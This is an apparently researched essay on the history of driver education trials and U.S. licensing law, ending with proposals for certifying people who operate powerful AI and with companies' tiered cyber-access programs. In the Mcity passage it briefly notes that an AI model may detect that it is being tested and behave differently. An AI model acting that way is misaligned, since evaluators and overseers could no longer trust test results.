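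In 1952 Allstate began offering a discount on car insurance to students who completed a high school course, and other insurers followed. These discounts gave families a financial reason to enroll their children. About 30 states reimbursed schools for at least part of the cost, and from 1966 the federal government gave the states matching funds. Carmakers sent schools free guidebooks, hoping that student drivers would become loyal customers.

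In many states, the law let students who took driver education get a license at 16, while everyone else had to wait until 18. By 1994, about 25 states required some form of driver education for a license before 18. For 16-year-olds who wanted to drive, getting a license two years earlier was probably a stronger reason to take the course than safety.

The courses grew faster than the supply of teachers. Schools borrowed teachers from other subjects, many of whom had little or no training and took the work for the extra pay. Smith writes that the states spent their federal grants mainly on expanding the courses and very little on improving or evaluating them. In NHTSA's *Driver Education Practices Selected States*, barely half of teenagers said they had received the required six hours on the road, and the average was 4.6 hours.

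### The claim that training halved accidents

In 1968 Neyhart said that "survey after survey" had found 50 to 60 percent fewer accidents and serious violations among drivers who had trained with professionals. Old Cars Weekly's *Keep your hands at 10 and 2!* quotes him as adding that nobody had ever shown otherwise.

A 1964 review for the American Automobile Association covered 30 studies and concluded that driver education reduced accidents and violations. But many of these studies compared teenagers who had chosen to take a course with teenagers who had not. In 1969 two other researchers, McGuire and Kersh, re-examined the 30 studies and found "gross errors in experimental design" in every one.

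Suppose a driver education course has no effect on crashes. Half of teenagers are careful, and 5 percent of them crash in their first year of driving. The other half are careless, and 25 percent of them crash. If 80 percent of the students who take the course are careful, and 80 percent of those who skip it are careless, then 9 percent of the trained drivers will crash, compared with 21 percent of the untrained. A survey would show that trained drivers were 57 percent less likely to crash.

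This example depends on careful teenagers choosing the course much more often than careless ones. With a 70-30 split, the difference falls to 42 percent, but it rises to 54 percent if the trained drivers also drive a fifth fewer miles. Something like this probably happened in practice. In 1966 Conger and colleagues accounted for intelligence and social class and found that the difference in collisions between trained and untrained teenagers disappeared. So Neyhart's statement that nobody had shown the contrary was already out of date.

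To offer the discount, insurers only needed to know that graduates of the course had fewer accidents. A government paying for the course also needed to know whether the course was the reason.

### The DeKalb County trial

NHTSA tried to settle the question with a randomized trial, which assigns students to training by chance so that the groups are alike at the start. The agency first listed more than 1,700 driving tasks and had experts rate each one's importance to safety. It then built a new course, the Safe Performance Curriculum, around the tasks rated most important. After a pilot in Kansas City, it set up the trial in the schools of DeKalb County, Georgia, in suburban Atlanta. The teaching ended in June 1981, and the project cost more than $4 million.

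The trial had three groups:

| Group | Students | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Full course | 5,464 | 70 to 80 hours in classrooms, in simulators, on a practice range and on the road, partly at night |
| Short course | 5,430 | 20 to 30 hours on the skills needed to pass the license test, with one hour on the road |
| Control | 5,444 | None from the schools |

The figure of 16,338 students comes from Williams and colleagues. An interim report by Weaver, Stock and colleagues, *Safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project*, gives 17,161 by June 1981, so the analysis may have left some students out.

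The researchers took only students who wanted a license as soon as possible. Before assigning students to groups, they sorted them by school, sex, grades and family circumstances so that each group had a similar mix. The same instructors, who had ten weeks of training, taught both courses at four specially built centers. Many parents of students in the control group also wanted the insurance discount, and the project arranged for them to get it.

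The results depend on whether one counts crashes among licensed drivers or among all the students in each group.

| Period | Crashes per licensed driver | Crashes per student |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | Lower in both course groups than in the control group | No reduction |
| Afterward | No difference | No reduction, or more crashes in the full-course group |

The official final report, *Evaluation of safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project* (Stock, Weaver and colleagues, 1983), emphasized the short-term benefit among licensed drivers. In 1986 Lund and colleagues followed everyone the project had assigned to a group, licensed or not. They found that students in the full course were significantly more likely to crash and to get traffic tickets than students in the control group. Neither course reduced crashes per student, even in the first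 six months after students became old enough for a license.

Both findings can be true because students who took a course got their licenses sooner. Counting only licensed drivers also undoes the randomization, since the students decided when to get a license. A course may lead teenagers who have little need to drive to get a license.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 teenagers in the control group get licenses and 15 percent of those 600 crash, which makes 90 crashes. In a course group of the same size, the same 600 get licenses and crash at the same rate, but the course leads another 200 to get licenses. These 200 drive half as much, and 7.5 percent of them crash, which adds 15 crashes. Total crashes rise to 105, but crashes per 100 licensed drivers fall from 15 to about 13, even though nobody drives any better. In DeKalb, the course probably had a smaller effect on how many students got licenses,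 because every student there already wanted one quickly. But licensed students in the control group did report driving more than those in the course groups.

The short course is another reason to doubt that better driving explains the early benefit. Its students had one hour on the road and did as well as full-course students. If better driving were responsible, the full course should have helped more. Full-course students scored higher than the others on a road test, but this did not lead to fewer crashes.

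### More young drivers

The number of crashes among teenagers depends on how many drive as well as on how safely they do it:

crashes per teenager = (share with a license) × (crashes per licensed driver)

A course that cuts crashes per licensed driver by 13 percent still increases total crashes if it raises the number of licensed teenagers by more than about 15 percent. Some of the extra crashes would otherwise have happened later, when the same people began driving at 18.

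In 1976, Connecticut stopped paying for high school driver education, and nine school systems dropped the course. *Crash involvement of teenaged drivers when driver education is eliminated* (Robertson, 1980) compared these communities with others of similar size that kept the course with local money. In the communities that dropped it, far fewer 16- and 17-year-olds got licenses, so the number of crashes involving them fell substantially.

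Williams and colleagues put the drop in licenses at 73 percent. This seems high for all the teenagers in a town, and may describe only those who would otherwise have taken the course. The school systems also chose whether to end the course, so the communities may have differed in other ways. But it is hard to think of another reason for licenses to fall so sharply just after the course ended.

An earlier comparison of 27 states, *Driver education and fatal crash involvement of teenaged drivers* (Robertson and Zador, 1978), supports the same conclusion. Robertson and Zador estimated that about 80 percent of the 16- and 17-year-olds who took a high school course would otherwise have waited until at least 18 to get a license. Licensed teenagers were no less likely to be in fatal crashes in states where more of them had taken the course. Education Week (1981) described a report in which an institute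 used findings like these to call for an end to high school driver education.

A course can also reduce licensing if it is expensive enough. In 1993 Louisiana required 15-year-olds to take 26 hours of instruction, which cost several hundred dollars, while anyone who waited until 16 needed only six hours. The number of 15-year-olds with licenses fell by about a third. Crashes per 15-year-old, licensed or not, fell by only 11 to 20 percent, which implies that crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose by roughly 20 to 33 percent. If the longer course prevented deaths and injuries, it seems to have done so by discouraging teenagers from driving.

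### Later trials and reviews

Randomized trials in other countries found no overall reduction in crashes either. An Australian trial assigned about 800 young men to one of three kinds of training or to no formal training. A New Zealand trial of 788 students compared those who took a course with eight hours behind the wheel to those who did not. A Swedish trial compared teenagers taught only by their parents to teenagers who also had professional lessons. Those with professional lessons had more collisions in the first year and fewer in the second, with no difference over the two years combined.

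The Australian and New Zealand trials were too small to show much. Williams and colleagues calculate that if 20 percent of new drivers crash in their first year, a trial needs 6,200 people in each group to reliably detect a 10 percent reduction, and 25,000 to detect a 5 percent reduction. By the same arithmetic, the New Zealand trial could reliably have detected only a reduction of more than a third. Even the DeKalb trial, which could detect a difference of about 15 percent, might have missed a smaller but worthwhile benefit.

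Reviewers have repeatedly found little evidence of a benefit. *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?* summarizes a 1999 review in which Vernick and colleagues examined nine studies. They found no convincing evidence that high school courses reduced crashes, but some evidence that the courses increased young people's involvement in crashes by getting them licensed earlier. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* reports the same negative result from a review by Roberts and Kwan, which combined three randomized trials, one each from Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

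These reviews draw on many of the same studies, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Reviewing the DeKalb trial again can catch mistakes in earlier interpretations, but it does not provide new evidence.

After the DeKalb study, NHTSA took driver education off its list of priorities, and federal funding fell. Schools and states short of money also spent less on it. Education Week (1991) reported that North Carolina's legislature was about to cut spending on the courses from $28 million to about $23 million. By 1994 apparently fewer than half of high schools offered any driver education, and commercial schools took over much of the teaching.

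### The defenders' replies

Some defenders of driver education think it is unfair to blame a course for the crashes of people it helped get a license. They argue that the state has decided that 16-year-olds may drive, and any group of drivers will have some crashes. Early driving also has benefits, such as getting to a job. Mayhew and Simpson replied in 1996 that society lets graduates of these courses drive early because it expects the courses to make them safer. If the courses don't, the state has to decide whether the extra mobility is worth the extra crashes.

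Others would judge a course by what students know and can do at the end of it. Patricia Waller, a researcher on driver licensing, asked in 1977 whether teachers should answer for how their students drive or only for whether they can drive adequately. History teachers, for example, are not held responsible for how their former students behave. This argument is a fair defense of the teachers but a weaker one of the course's special legal status, which supporters had long justified by promising fewer accidents.

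DeKalb's age is a stronger objection. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study came before graduated licensing, modern cars, modern training standards and cell phones. It also cites a reanalysis that found 13.1 percent fewer crashes in the first six months after licensing, when new drivers are most at risk. Limits on night driving and passengers might now prevent some of the crashes that used to result from licensing students sooner.

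Walshe and colleagues call that reanalysis the most rigorous. Williams and colleagues give similar praise to the analyses by Lund and by Davis, which found harm, and Williams was one of Lund's co-authors. Which analysis to use depends mostly on the question. A parent whose child will get a license at 16 regardless wants to know how trained and untrained drivers compare, and the DeKalb results may be somewhat encouraging on that point. A legislature deciding whether to offer a course also needs to count the additional drivers it would produce.

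Denmark had a more encouraging result after it introduced a new compulsory program in 1986 with progressively harder lessons on the road and at night. Crashes fell by 35 percent among the drivers it affected and by 17 percent among drivers aged 25 to 54. This is a reduction of about 22 percent relative to the older group, although the two age groups might have followed different trends anyway.

*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, a study favorable to training, covered 136,643 new drivers in Ohio in 2018 and 2019. At the time, Ohio required professional lessons only for people licensed before 18. According to *The Long-Term Safety Benefits of Quality Teen Driver Education*, published by 911 Driving School, a company that sells lessons, drivers licensed at 16 had 27 percent fewer crashes in their first two months than those licensed at 18, and 14 percent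 fewer in their first year.

These differences are large, but lessons are only one possible reason for them. The younger drivers also had to follow Ohio's graduated licensing rules. The study accounted for neighborhood, time with a learner's permit and performance on the license examination, but not for how much each person drove. It also compared people in their first year of driving, whatever their age, so it could not count the crashes that people avoided by not driving at 16 and 17.

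### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Driver education clearly teaches people to operate a car, but nobody has convincingly shown that the usual American course reduces crashes among teenagers as a whole. Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016), in *Learning to Drive Safely*, concluded that only graduated licensing had been shown to make young beginners safer. The newer studies justify testing training again under current rules, but they are not strong enough to overturn that conclusion.

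Legislatures have required driver education without waiting for better evidence. Georgia, where the DeKalb trial took place, introduced requirements in 2005 under Joshua's Law. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Driver Education* (2024) describes the law as a response to fatal teenage crashes. Walshe and colleagues cite a 2022 review that found 17 states, including Neyhart's Pennsylvania, did not require professional driving lessons for young drivers.

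Walshe and colleagues are running a randomized trial in Pennsylvania. They began enrolling 16- and 17-year-old learners in August 2024 and plan to have 333 in each of three groups. One group gets six hours of lessons with a professional instructor, another gets about two hours of online training in spotting hazards, and the control group takes an online course on vehicle maintenance and seat belts. The researchers expect to finish collecting the main data in December 2027.

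The trial is far too small to detect a modest change in crashes, so it will use a phone app to count how often new drivers brake hard per 100 miles, a measure that earlier research has linked to crash risk. Counting per mile addresses the objection that trained and untrained drivers may drive different amounts. But the trial enrolls only teenagers who already have a learner's permit and plan to get a license. It could show that lessons make these teenagers better drivers without showing how total crashes would change if a state offered lessons to everyone.

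## South Dakota and the federal standards

When Wyoming began licensing drivers in 1947, South Dakota became the only state that did not. By the end of 1948, all six of its neighbors also examined new drivers. South Dakota began requiring a license in 1954 and an examination in 1959. Congress began to take a direct part in licensing in 1960.

### Driving in South Dakota before 1954

South Dakota had few people to enforce any traffic law. Its first highway patrol, in 1935, had ten men to cover 2,000 miles of hard-surfaced road and 4,000 miles of gravel, or about 600 miles each, according to the patrol's official history. Their cars had no radios, so they telephoned from filling stations now and then to ask whether anyone needed them. By the mid-1950s the force had grown to forty.

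The Sioux Falls Argus-Leader (1953) reported how a court dealt with a dangerous driver in South Dakota, which did not license drivers. An Iowa man pleaded guilty to driving while intoxicated. The court sentenced him to a year in jail, fined him $250 and barred him from driving in the state for a year. It also made him surrender his car's plates and title, and he had to post a $2,000 bond or an insurance policy before he could drive there again.

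The penalties applied mostly to the car, as they had in North Carolina in 1909. If the man borrowed a car with South Dakota plates and a patrolman stopped him, his lack of a license would not have seemed unusual, because South Dakotans had none either. The newspaper does not mention any notice to Iowa, which had licensed drivers since 1931 and could have revoked his license there.

The same page reports that two drivers fined $20 for speeding could save $5 by attending a "drivers' institute". So a Sioux Falls court could send people to a class after an offense, although the state had not required them to show any competence before they drove. In another case, a fifteen-year-old truant told a judge he had been promised a car if he went to school. His principal objected that grade school students could not drive to school.

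South Dakotans also had trouble when they left the state. Iowa allowed visitors from states without licenses thirty days of driving. A Sioux Falls salesman who visited Iowa customers every working day would have used up that allowance in six weeks, if officials had counted the days. A driver whose license Iowa had revoked could also move to South Dakota, which had no licensing office to turn him away.

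### The county permit and the law of 1959

The Federal Highway Administration dates South Dakota's first license law to 1954. Some accounts give 1953, and both could be right if the legislature passed the law in 1953 and it took effect the next year. Nix notes that the state issued its first licenses without an examination.

In its report on the 1959 law, the Argus-Leader (1959) calls the earlier document a "permit" and says that counties issued it. South Dakota therefore began with counties issuing permits to drivers, much as Missouri counties had issued licenses for cars half a century before.

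The 1959 legislature repealed the permit law and had the state's Motor Vehicle Department issue licenses from July 1. Existing permits stayed valid until they expired, so the two systems overlapped. The legislators had forgotten to say who would replace a lost permit. Jesse Schnider, the motor vehicle commissioner, asked the attorney general, who advised that the department had no authority to copy a county's document. The driver would have to get a certified copy from the county treasurer, who would keep the fee.

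The 1959 act also introduced the examination. In the version the South Dakota Legislature now publishes, the section covers eyesight, road signs and traffic law, and requires "an actual demonstration" that the applicant can control a vehicle. This wording is more definite than that of the model act of 1926. The state must offer the examination within thirty days of the application, either in the applicant's county or conveniently close by in a neighboring one. The legislature has amended the section several times, so some of the wording may be newer than 1959.

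The section requires the state to examine "each applicant", which, read literally, would include permit holders once their permits expired. Another part of the act may have exempted them from the examination, as the model act did.

The Argus-Leader's report names no opponents of either law. Farm families had objected to license laws elsewhere, and South Dakota let 14-year-olds get licenses, which suggests that its legislators listened to similar objections, but this is conjecture.

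### The 240 deaths of 1958

Popular accounts trace the examination to 1958, when 240 people died on South Dakota's roads. The number is correct, and it was a record according to the Highway Patrol's history. Deaths had risen by a third from 179 in 1953, too large an increase to attribute to chance. The timing is also consistent with these accounts, since the legislature had passed the new law by early April 1959.

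But the Highway Patrol's history describes a different response to the deaths, an executive order that put unmarked cars and cars of various colors on patrol for a time. The history does not mention a driver's test in this connection, and it says that deaths were already rising in 1956, when a $40 million road-building program began. By 1959 every other state examined its drivers, which gave South Dakota a reason to adopt a test whether or not deaths were rising.

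The record death toll probably made the law easier to pass, but we would need the legislature's debates to know whether it was the reason for the law. If legislators expected the test to reduce deaths, the first decade was disappointing, because 296 people died in 1969. That figure is weak evidence about the test itself, since people were driving more and many of them had started before 1959.

### The states that tested late

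South Dakota was one of six states that began examining drivers in the 1950s. The dates here are the federal ones, except for Missouri's corrected license date of 1937.

| State | License | Examination | Gap in years | Neighboring states already examining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 1927 | 1951 | 24 | All |
| Idaho | 1935 | 1951 | 16 | All |
| Missouri | 1937 | 1952 | 15 | 7 of 8 |
| Illinois | 1939 | 1953 | 14 | 4 of 5 |
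| Wisconsin | 1929 | 1956 | 27 | All |
| South Dakota | 1954 | 1959 | 5 | All |

Wisconsin was less late than it appears, because it had local tests earlier. Among the other late states, Illinois had Chicago, while Idaho and South Dakota were mostly farms and open country, so the amount of traffic doesn't explain their delay.

All six states passed their license laws after Hoover's conference had published a model act that included an examination, and nearly all their neighbors were running examinations they could have copied. I think the most likely explanation is that a license without a test already gave a state most of what its officials wanted, which was a file of drivers, a fee and something to revoke. An examination would have added the cost of examiners and complaints from people who failed. This would explain why a state could license drivers for twenty years without testing them,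 though it doesn't explain why some states did this and others didn't.

The Second World War accounts for part of the delay. No state adopted a license law or an examination from 1942 through 1945. Seven states then began examining drivers between 1946 and 1949, and the six in the table followed. Without the war, some of the six might have acted in the early 1940s, but Arizona and Wisconsin had already waited more than a decade.

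### A register of lost licenses

Once every state required a license, a driver who lost his in one state could try to get another in a different state. The application might ask about earlier revocations, but a clerk had no easy way to check the answer.

In *Public Law 86-660* (1960), an act of three short sections, Congress directed the Secretary of Commerce to keep a register of people whose licenses a state or local government had revoked for drunk driving or for a traffic violation involving a death. A state could then ask whether an applicant was on the list, which became the National Driver Register.

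The register's coverage was narrow at first. The model act also required revocation for three reckless driving charges in a year, but a driver who lost his license that way would not have been on the federal list unless somebody had died. The act also did not require states to report to the register or consult it.

By 1978 all fifty states were sending in records, and the register had come to include suspensions. But *The National Driver Register* (1978), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the register had failed in its basic purpose of keeping states from licensing people who had lost their licenses elsewhere. Some states sent only part of what the register needed, citing legal restrictions, data-processing costs, slow replies and inaccurate information.

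These complaints reinforced one another. A state that reported a revocation did the work, while the benefit went to whichever state the driver applied to next. If many states therefore reported badly, inquiries got poor answers, and even a conscientious state had less reason to make them.

Computers helped states share driver records. *Public Law 97-364* (1982) had the federal government run a register for exchanging them electronically. The new version of the register pointed the inquiring state to the state that held the record. In 1996, according to Teets, it had entries on about 24 million people and handled about 127,000 inquiries a day, of which nearly 3,700, or 3 percent, turned up a match. Participation was still voluntary, and some states' records were still incomplete.

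Even a complete register would have caught a driver only when he applied for a license. Many people who lost their licenses never applied for another and kept driving. In the Transportation Research Board's 1974 collection, John Kerrick mentioned one state that estimated it had 400,000 unlicensed drivers. Checking applicants would also have missed anyone who got a second license before losing the first.

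### Highway money and the 1966 standard

The Highway Safety Act of 1966 required every state to have a safety program that met federal standards. A state without an approved program could lose 10 percent of its federal highway construction money. The standard on driver licensing called for an examination, one license per driver, and a new check of eyesight and traffic knowledge at least every four years.

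The threat of losing ten percent of the federal share was serious for South Dakota because it would have more than doubled what the state paid to acquire land for Interstate highways. The Argus-Leader reported in 1959 that the federal government paid 91.2 percent of that cost and the state paid 8.8 percent. On $100 worth of land, losing a tenth of the federal share would have added $9.12 to the state's $8.80.

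The states still did not do everything the standard called for. Teets found that in 1996, 38 states rechecked drivers' vision at renewal, but none routinely retested their knowledge of the law. Only Utah routinely required another driving test, and only of people who renewed in person. By then Congress had turned the standards into guidelines. States also generally waived the road test for newcomers with a valid license from elsewhere. Someone who got an Illinois license in 1950 without a test could have moved to a stricter state and renewed for decades without ever taking a road test.

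### Truck drivers and the act of 1986

Early license laws had singled out chauffeurs because they drove for pay, and the rules depended less on the type of vehicle. As late as the 1980s, many states let anyone with an ordinary license drive a tractor-trailer or a bus. Others issued separate licenses for different classes of vehicle, but some of these did not test the applicant in a truck. In either case, a person could pass the road test in a car and then legally drive a loaded semitrailer.

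Truckers also had a particular use for extra licenses, since they worked and got tickets in many states. Suppose every state suspends a driver after three convictions in a year. A trucker with one license loses it at the third conviction. If he has licenses from four states and takes turns using them, he can get eight convictions without losing any. After the ninth, he loses one license but can keep driving with the other three.

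The states had tried to deal with this themselves. Under the Driver License Compact, one of the agreements Congress authorized in 1958, member states reported convictions to a driver's home state and promoted the rule of one license per person. Membership was voluntary, and five states still had not joined in 1996.

The Commercial Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1986 made the rule binding on drivers of heavy trucks and buses. These drivers could hold only one license, and the federal government would set minimum standards for their tests. States had until April 1992 to comply and risked losing highway money if they failed. They still gave the tests and issued the licenses, but applicants now had to take the road test in the type of vehicle they meant to drive.

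Licensing remained looser for ordinary motorists. The Federal Highway Administration's *Highway Statistics 2004* still listed fraudulent multiple licenses among the reasons official counts of drivers could be too high. It also noted that some states counted people who had moved away until their old licenses expired.

### Whether Congress should have acted sooner

National minimums came after universal adoption partly because Congress needed the states to carry them out. In 1930 a federal testing standard would have meant creating an office in every state without a license law or sending out federal examiners. By 1966 every state had such an office, and the federal government only had to say what it should do. The Interstate program, begun in 1956, had also greatly increased the money that Congress could threaten to withhold. But federal highway aid was decades older, so Congress had some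 leverage earlier and chose not to use it to impose testing standards.

The law would probably have allowed an earlier federal rule, at least for traffic between states. In *Hendrick* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld state regulation on the understanding that Congress had not yet acted. The practical case for a federal rule was also strong, because reciprocity required a state with careful examiners to admit drivers from states with none, and it could do nothing about their training. The case was strongest for trucks. In February 1953 an axle salesman told a Sioux Falls service club that trucks carried 75 percent of the tonnage in the nation's commerce. He had an interest in promoting trucking, and tonnage doesn't account for distance, but trucking was plainly a national business more than thirty years before Congress set a standard for testing its drivers.

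However, nobody had good evidence that examinations reduced deaths, and a national rule in the 1930s would have rested on the National Safety Council's weak comparison. Enforcement would also have been weak in states with as few patrolmen as South Dakota. A low federal minimum might also have become the norm. Any bill that could pass in 1930 would probably have waived the test for everyone already driving, and states might have felt less pressure to require more.

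These objections apply mainly to a national examination. They are much weaker against a national rule about records, which would not have depended on whether tests worked. By 1940, when 44 states licensed drivers, Congress could have required them to report every revocation and to refuse a license to anyone who already had one from another state. Matching the records would have been slow and full of errors, as it still was with computers in 1978, but clerks could have done it by mail, without new examiners.

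## Certifying the people who operate powerful AI systems

As of December 2026, the closest thing to a driver's license for AI comes from private companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems, vet some customers before letting them use certain abilities. The European Union requires employers to help their staff learn about AI, but the staff don't have to pass a test. Several proposals would go further and require operator certification, meaning that people must show competence or undergo vetting before they operate a hazardous system.

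### Testing the user, the organization or the machine

The most literal proposal is an AI driver's license. Anyone using an advanced AI system would need a license, and companies offering these systems would have to check that their customers had one. An international body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, would decide what applicants must know. Independent organizations would run an online course and examination, and national governments would audit them and penalize companies that broke the rules.

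The course and test together would take five to twelve hours, cost little and require proof of identity. There would be one class of license, permanent unless new models required more training. There would be no background check, because it would add cost and delay.

Leaving out background checks weakens the proposal, since one of its main purposes is to prevent deliberate misuse. A person who plans to break into a company's computers can still pass an ethics course. Switzerland's firearm license, one of the systems the proposal draws on, requires a clean criminal record but no safety training. Applicants taking an online examination could also ask an AI system for the answers, a problem Rhode Island's examiners never faced in 1908. Supervised test centers would solve this but cost more.

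Deciding who needs the license is also hard. The proposal would apply to systems that European law classifies as high-risk, but that category depends largely on what people use a system for. A recruiter whose software ranks job applicants would need a license, while someone using a general-purpose model to look for flaws in other people's software might not.

An essay in Time uses the American military as its model, since it trusts hundreds of thousands of people, most of them under 30, with very powerful weapons. Depending on the job, service members must complete courses, apprenticeships and oral examinations before they can steer a ship or fire a weapon. Units must also qualify, such as an aircraft carrier and its pilots, who have to show that they can work together. Some decisions need a second person's approval. An officer authorized to launch weapons, for example, must still ask the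 ship's captain before launching certain types.

For AI, this would mean qualifying both users and the organizations they work for, and reserving the most serious decisions for people with specific authority. For especially dangerous work, such as designing biological agents, each user would have a number like the one on a driver's license, so courts and police could trace misuse. Governments and professional societies would start by collecting reports of harm from AI, and regulators would then run small trials in different places.

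The military can enforce such rules because it controls who comes aboard the ship, while an AI company sells to strangers. The Time essay acknowledges that this makes the military unusual, but suggests that regulation or economic incentives could have the same effect on civilians. It also accepts that qualifications would create paperwork, keep some people out and perhaps only inconvenience those who intend harm, but argues that engineering rules would also be slow and bureaucratic, and would never be enough by themselves.

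Another approach is to test the machine. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, argue that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust in autonomous systems than technical checklists. Sivak and Schoettle had earlier proposed a licensing test for self-driving cars, according to the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* They pointed out that sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers, so the cars will not all drive equally well.

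Researchers have since built such a test at Mcity, the university's center for self-driving cars. They wrote in The Hill that one part gives a car about 50 tests on the road, and the other tests its software in especially dangerous situations. They ran the road test on several commercial systems and found faults that the developers needed to fix.

This makes sense for a self-driving car, which is both the vehicle and the driver. Thousands of cars can run the same software, so one test can cover them all. But trust is a different goal from safety. Americans are familiar with the driving test, yet there is little good evidence that it prevents crashes. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently afterward, as human drivers do.

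### Licensing developers

Licensing the companies that build AI is separate from certifying the people who operate it, and is closer to licensing a car factory than a driver. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for an agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away.

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) gives a former Federal Communications Commission chairman's detailed objection to licensing AI developers. The commission has issued more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. In his experience, keeping out everyone without a license gave the license holders economic power, then political power, which they used to weaken the public duties that came with their licenses. He expected an AI license to protect the large companies that were asking for it.

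He also thought it would miss the many smaller models that anyone could download for free. He compared AI with pirate radio. One illegal station that the commission shut down consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He preferred a new federal agency that would set standards of behavior for all AI, whoever built it.

The objection about exclusion is much weaker against licensing users. Only a limited number of stations can broadcast in one city without interference, but a state can license every driver who passes. A cheap license open to anyone would not give its holders much power over other people.

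Developer licensing can be defended too. Without licensing, a standard usually takes effect only after a company has broken it, whereas a licensing agency could stop a dangerous system before its release. A capability threshold for licenses would also spare small competitors and cover the systems that could do the most damage. But neither argument addresses pirate AI, which is as much a problem for user licensing as for developer licensing.

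### The European rules on competence

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a public rule on the competence of users. Article 4 applies to companies that supply AI systems and to "deployers", meaning people and organizations that use AI beyond personal purposes. Its original 2024 wording, in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required both to do what they could to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to understand its risks.

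The European Union weakened this requirement in July 2026. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, requires suppliers and deployers to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but doesn't require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) describes the change as a compromise between the Council, which represents the national governments and wanted a voluntary rule, and the European Parliament, which wanted a more prescriptive one.

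An employer could probably comply with the rule by offering a course with no test. The employee receives no permit, and the state has nothing to revoke, so the rule has more in common with driver education than with a driver's license. It covers people who use AI at work but not those who use it only in their private lives, much as New York's early rules for chauffeurs covered people who drove for work.

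Article 26 is stricter but covers only high-risk systems. Its second paragraph requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system, according to Agent Liability EU, a guide written before the July amendments. For example, an employer that uses AI to rank job applicants would need someone capable of checking the rankings. The employer chooses that person and does not need an outside examiner's approval.

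Few organizations have to comply with the high-risk rules yet, because the July amendments also postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 16 months for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 12 months for AI built into regulated products. The new deadlines are December 2, 2027, for the first group and August 2, 2028, for the second.

State laws on advanced AI in Illinois, New York and California regulate developers, not users. Anthropic, for example, has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, but its customers don't need a license under that law. So far, the states' approach is similar to regulating car manufacturers without licensing drivers.

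### Tiered access

AI companies have gone further than governments by introducing tiered access, in which a developer gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public. They have concentrated on cybersecurity, where a person who finds a flaw in a program can help repair it or use it to break in.

OpenAI started its program on February 5, 2026, with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals could verify their identity automatically, and the models would then refuse fewer of their requests for help with security work. In April the company added more tiers and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them.

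The restrictions became more important in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. The rating meant that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI limited the strongest of these capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* explained that the public version would review code for security problems but refuse to write a working demonstration of an attack.

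By the end of November the program was called Daybreak and had the following levels, according to OpenAI's guide for applicants:

| Level | Who can get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Models with their normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, but generally not on GPT-6 Astra or its successor |
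| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on all the main models, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red customers with a separate approval | The most capable specialist model |

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and risk, and whether they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It may also ask about an organization's security capabilities. The guide doesn't mention an examination. The company judges competence from what people tell it, as Washington State did when it required two signatures in 1921.

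When OpenAI approves an organization, an administrator there decides which employees can use the new access. Missouri did something similar in 1903, when it licensed cars and let their owners decide who drove them.

Anthropic has released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against dangerous requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted people and organizations. When it launched in September, only certain organizations in the United States could use Mythos, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

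Biology researchers apply through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, and security professionals apply through its Cyber Verification Program. On October 6 the company divided the cyber program into three tiers. Members of an earlier program for organizations that protect important software moved into the Specialized Access tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

The case for tiered access is that strict safeguards also hinder useful work. When Anthropic released the previous version of Fable, its safeguards interrupted fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but some of the interrupted requests were harmless. Vetted users can also accomplish a lot. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported that early research with the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Mozilla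 has since fixed many of them.

A company can withdraw access after granting it, as an approval email from Anthropic to one customer shows (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026). The approval covered only one organization and the uses described in its application. Anthropic would keep monitoring the customer, and it reserved the right to narrow or revoke the approval if the customer's activity went beyond what Anthropic had allowed.

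OpenAI also limits customers' access to the organization and project named in their approval, but its guide contains no procedure for revocation or appeal. The company can end everyone's access to a model by retiring it, as it plans to do with an early cyber model in February 2027.

Since *Bell v. Burson* in 1971, states have had to follow fair procedures when they take away a driver's license. That rule doesn't bind private companies, so a security researcher who loses access to an AI system may have only a contract to rely on. Contracts can also restrict disclosure. In May 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no organization should have to accept contract terms that stop it from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic changed its policy amid such pressure, according to Quartz (2026).

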